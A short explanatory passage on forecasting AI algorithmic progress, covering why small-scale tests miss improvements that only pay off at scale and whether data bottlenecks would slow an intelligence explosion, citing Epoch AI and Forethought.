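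Small-scale screening works badly for ideas that help only at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes such improvements, which brought little benefit or even hurt performance in small tests. Repeating a small test with more seeds would only make researchers more confident in wrongly rejecting them. Researchers could instead test each tweak at several sizes and look for a trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did, but that trend may not continue to the largest models.

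Automated researchers might also make progress through better data, for example by building new problems and environments for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers this a possible way around the shortage of compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) concludes that the need for new data would slow an explosion but probably not stop it. Epoch AI's author is more skeptical because compute is limited, and estimates a 15 percent chance that software becomes 100,000 times as efficient within a year.
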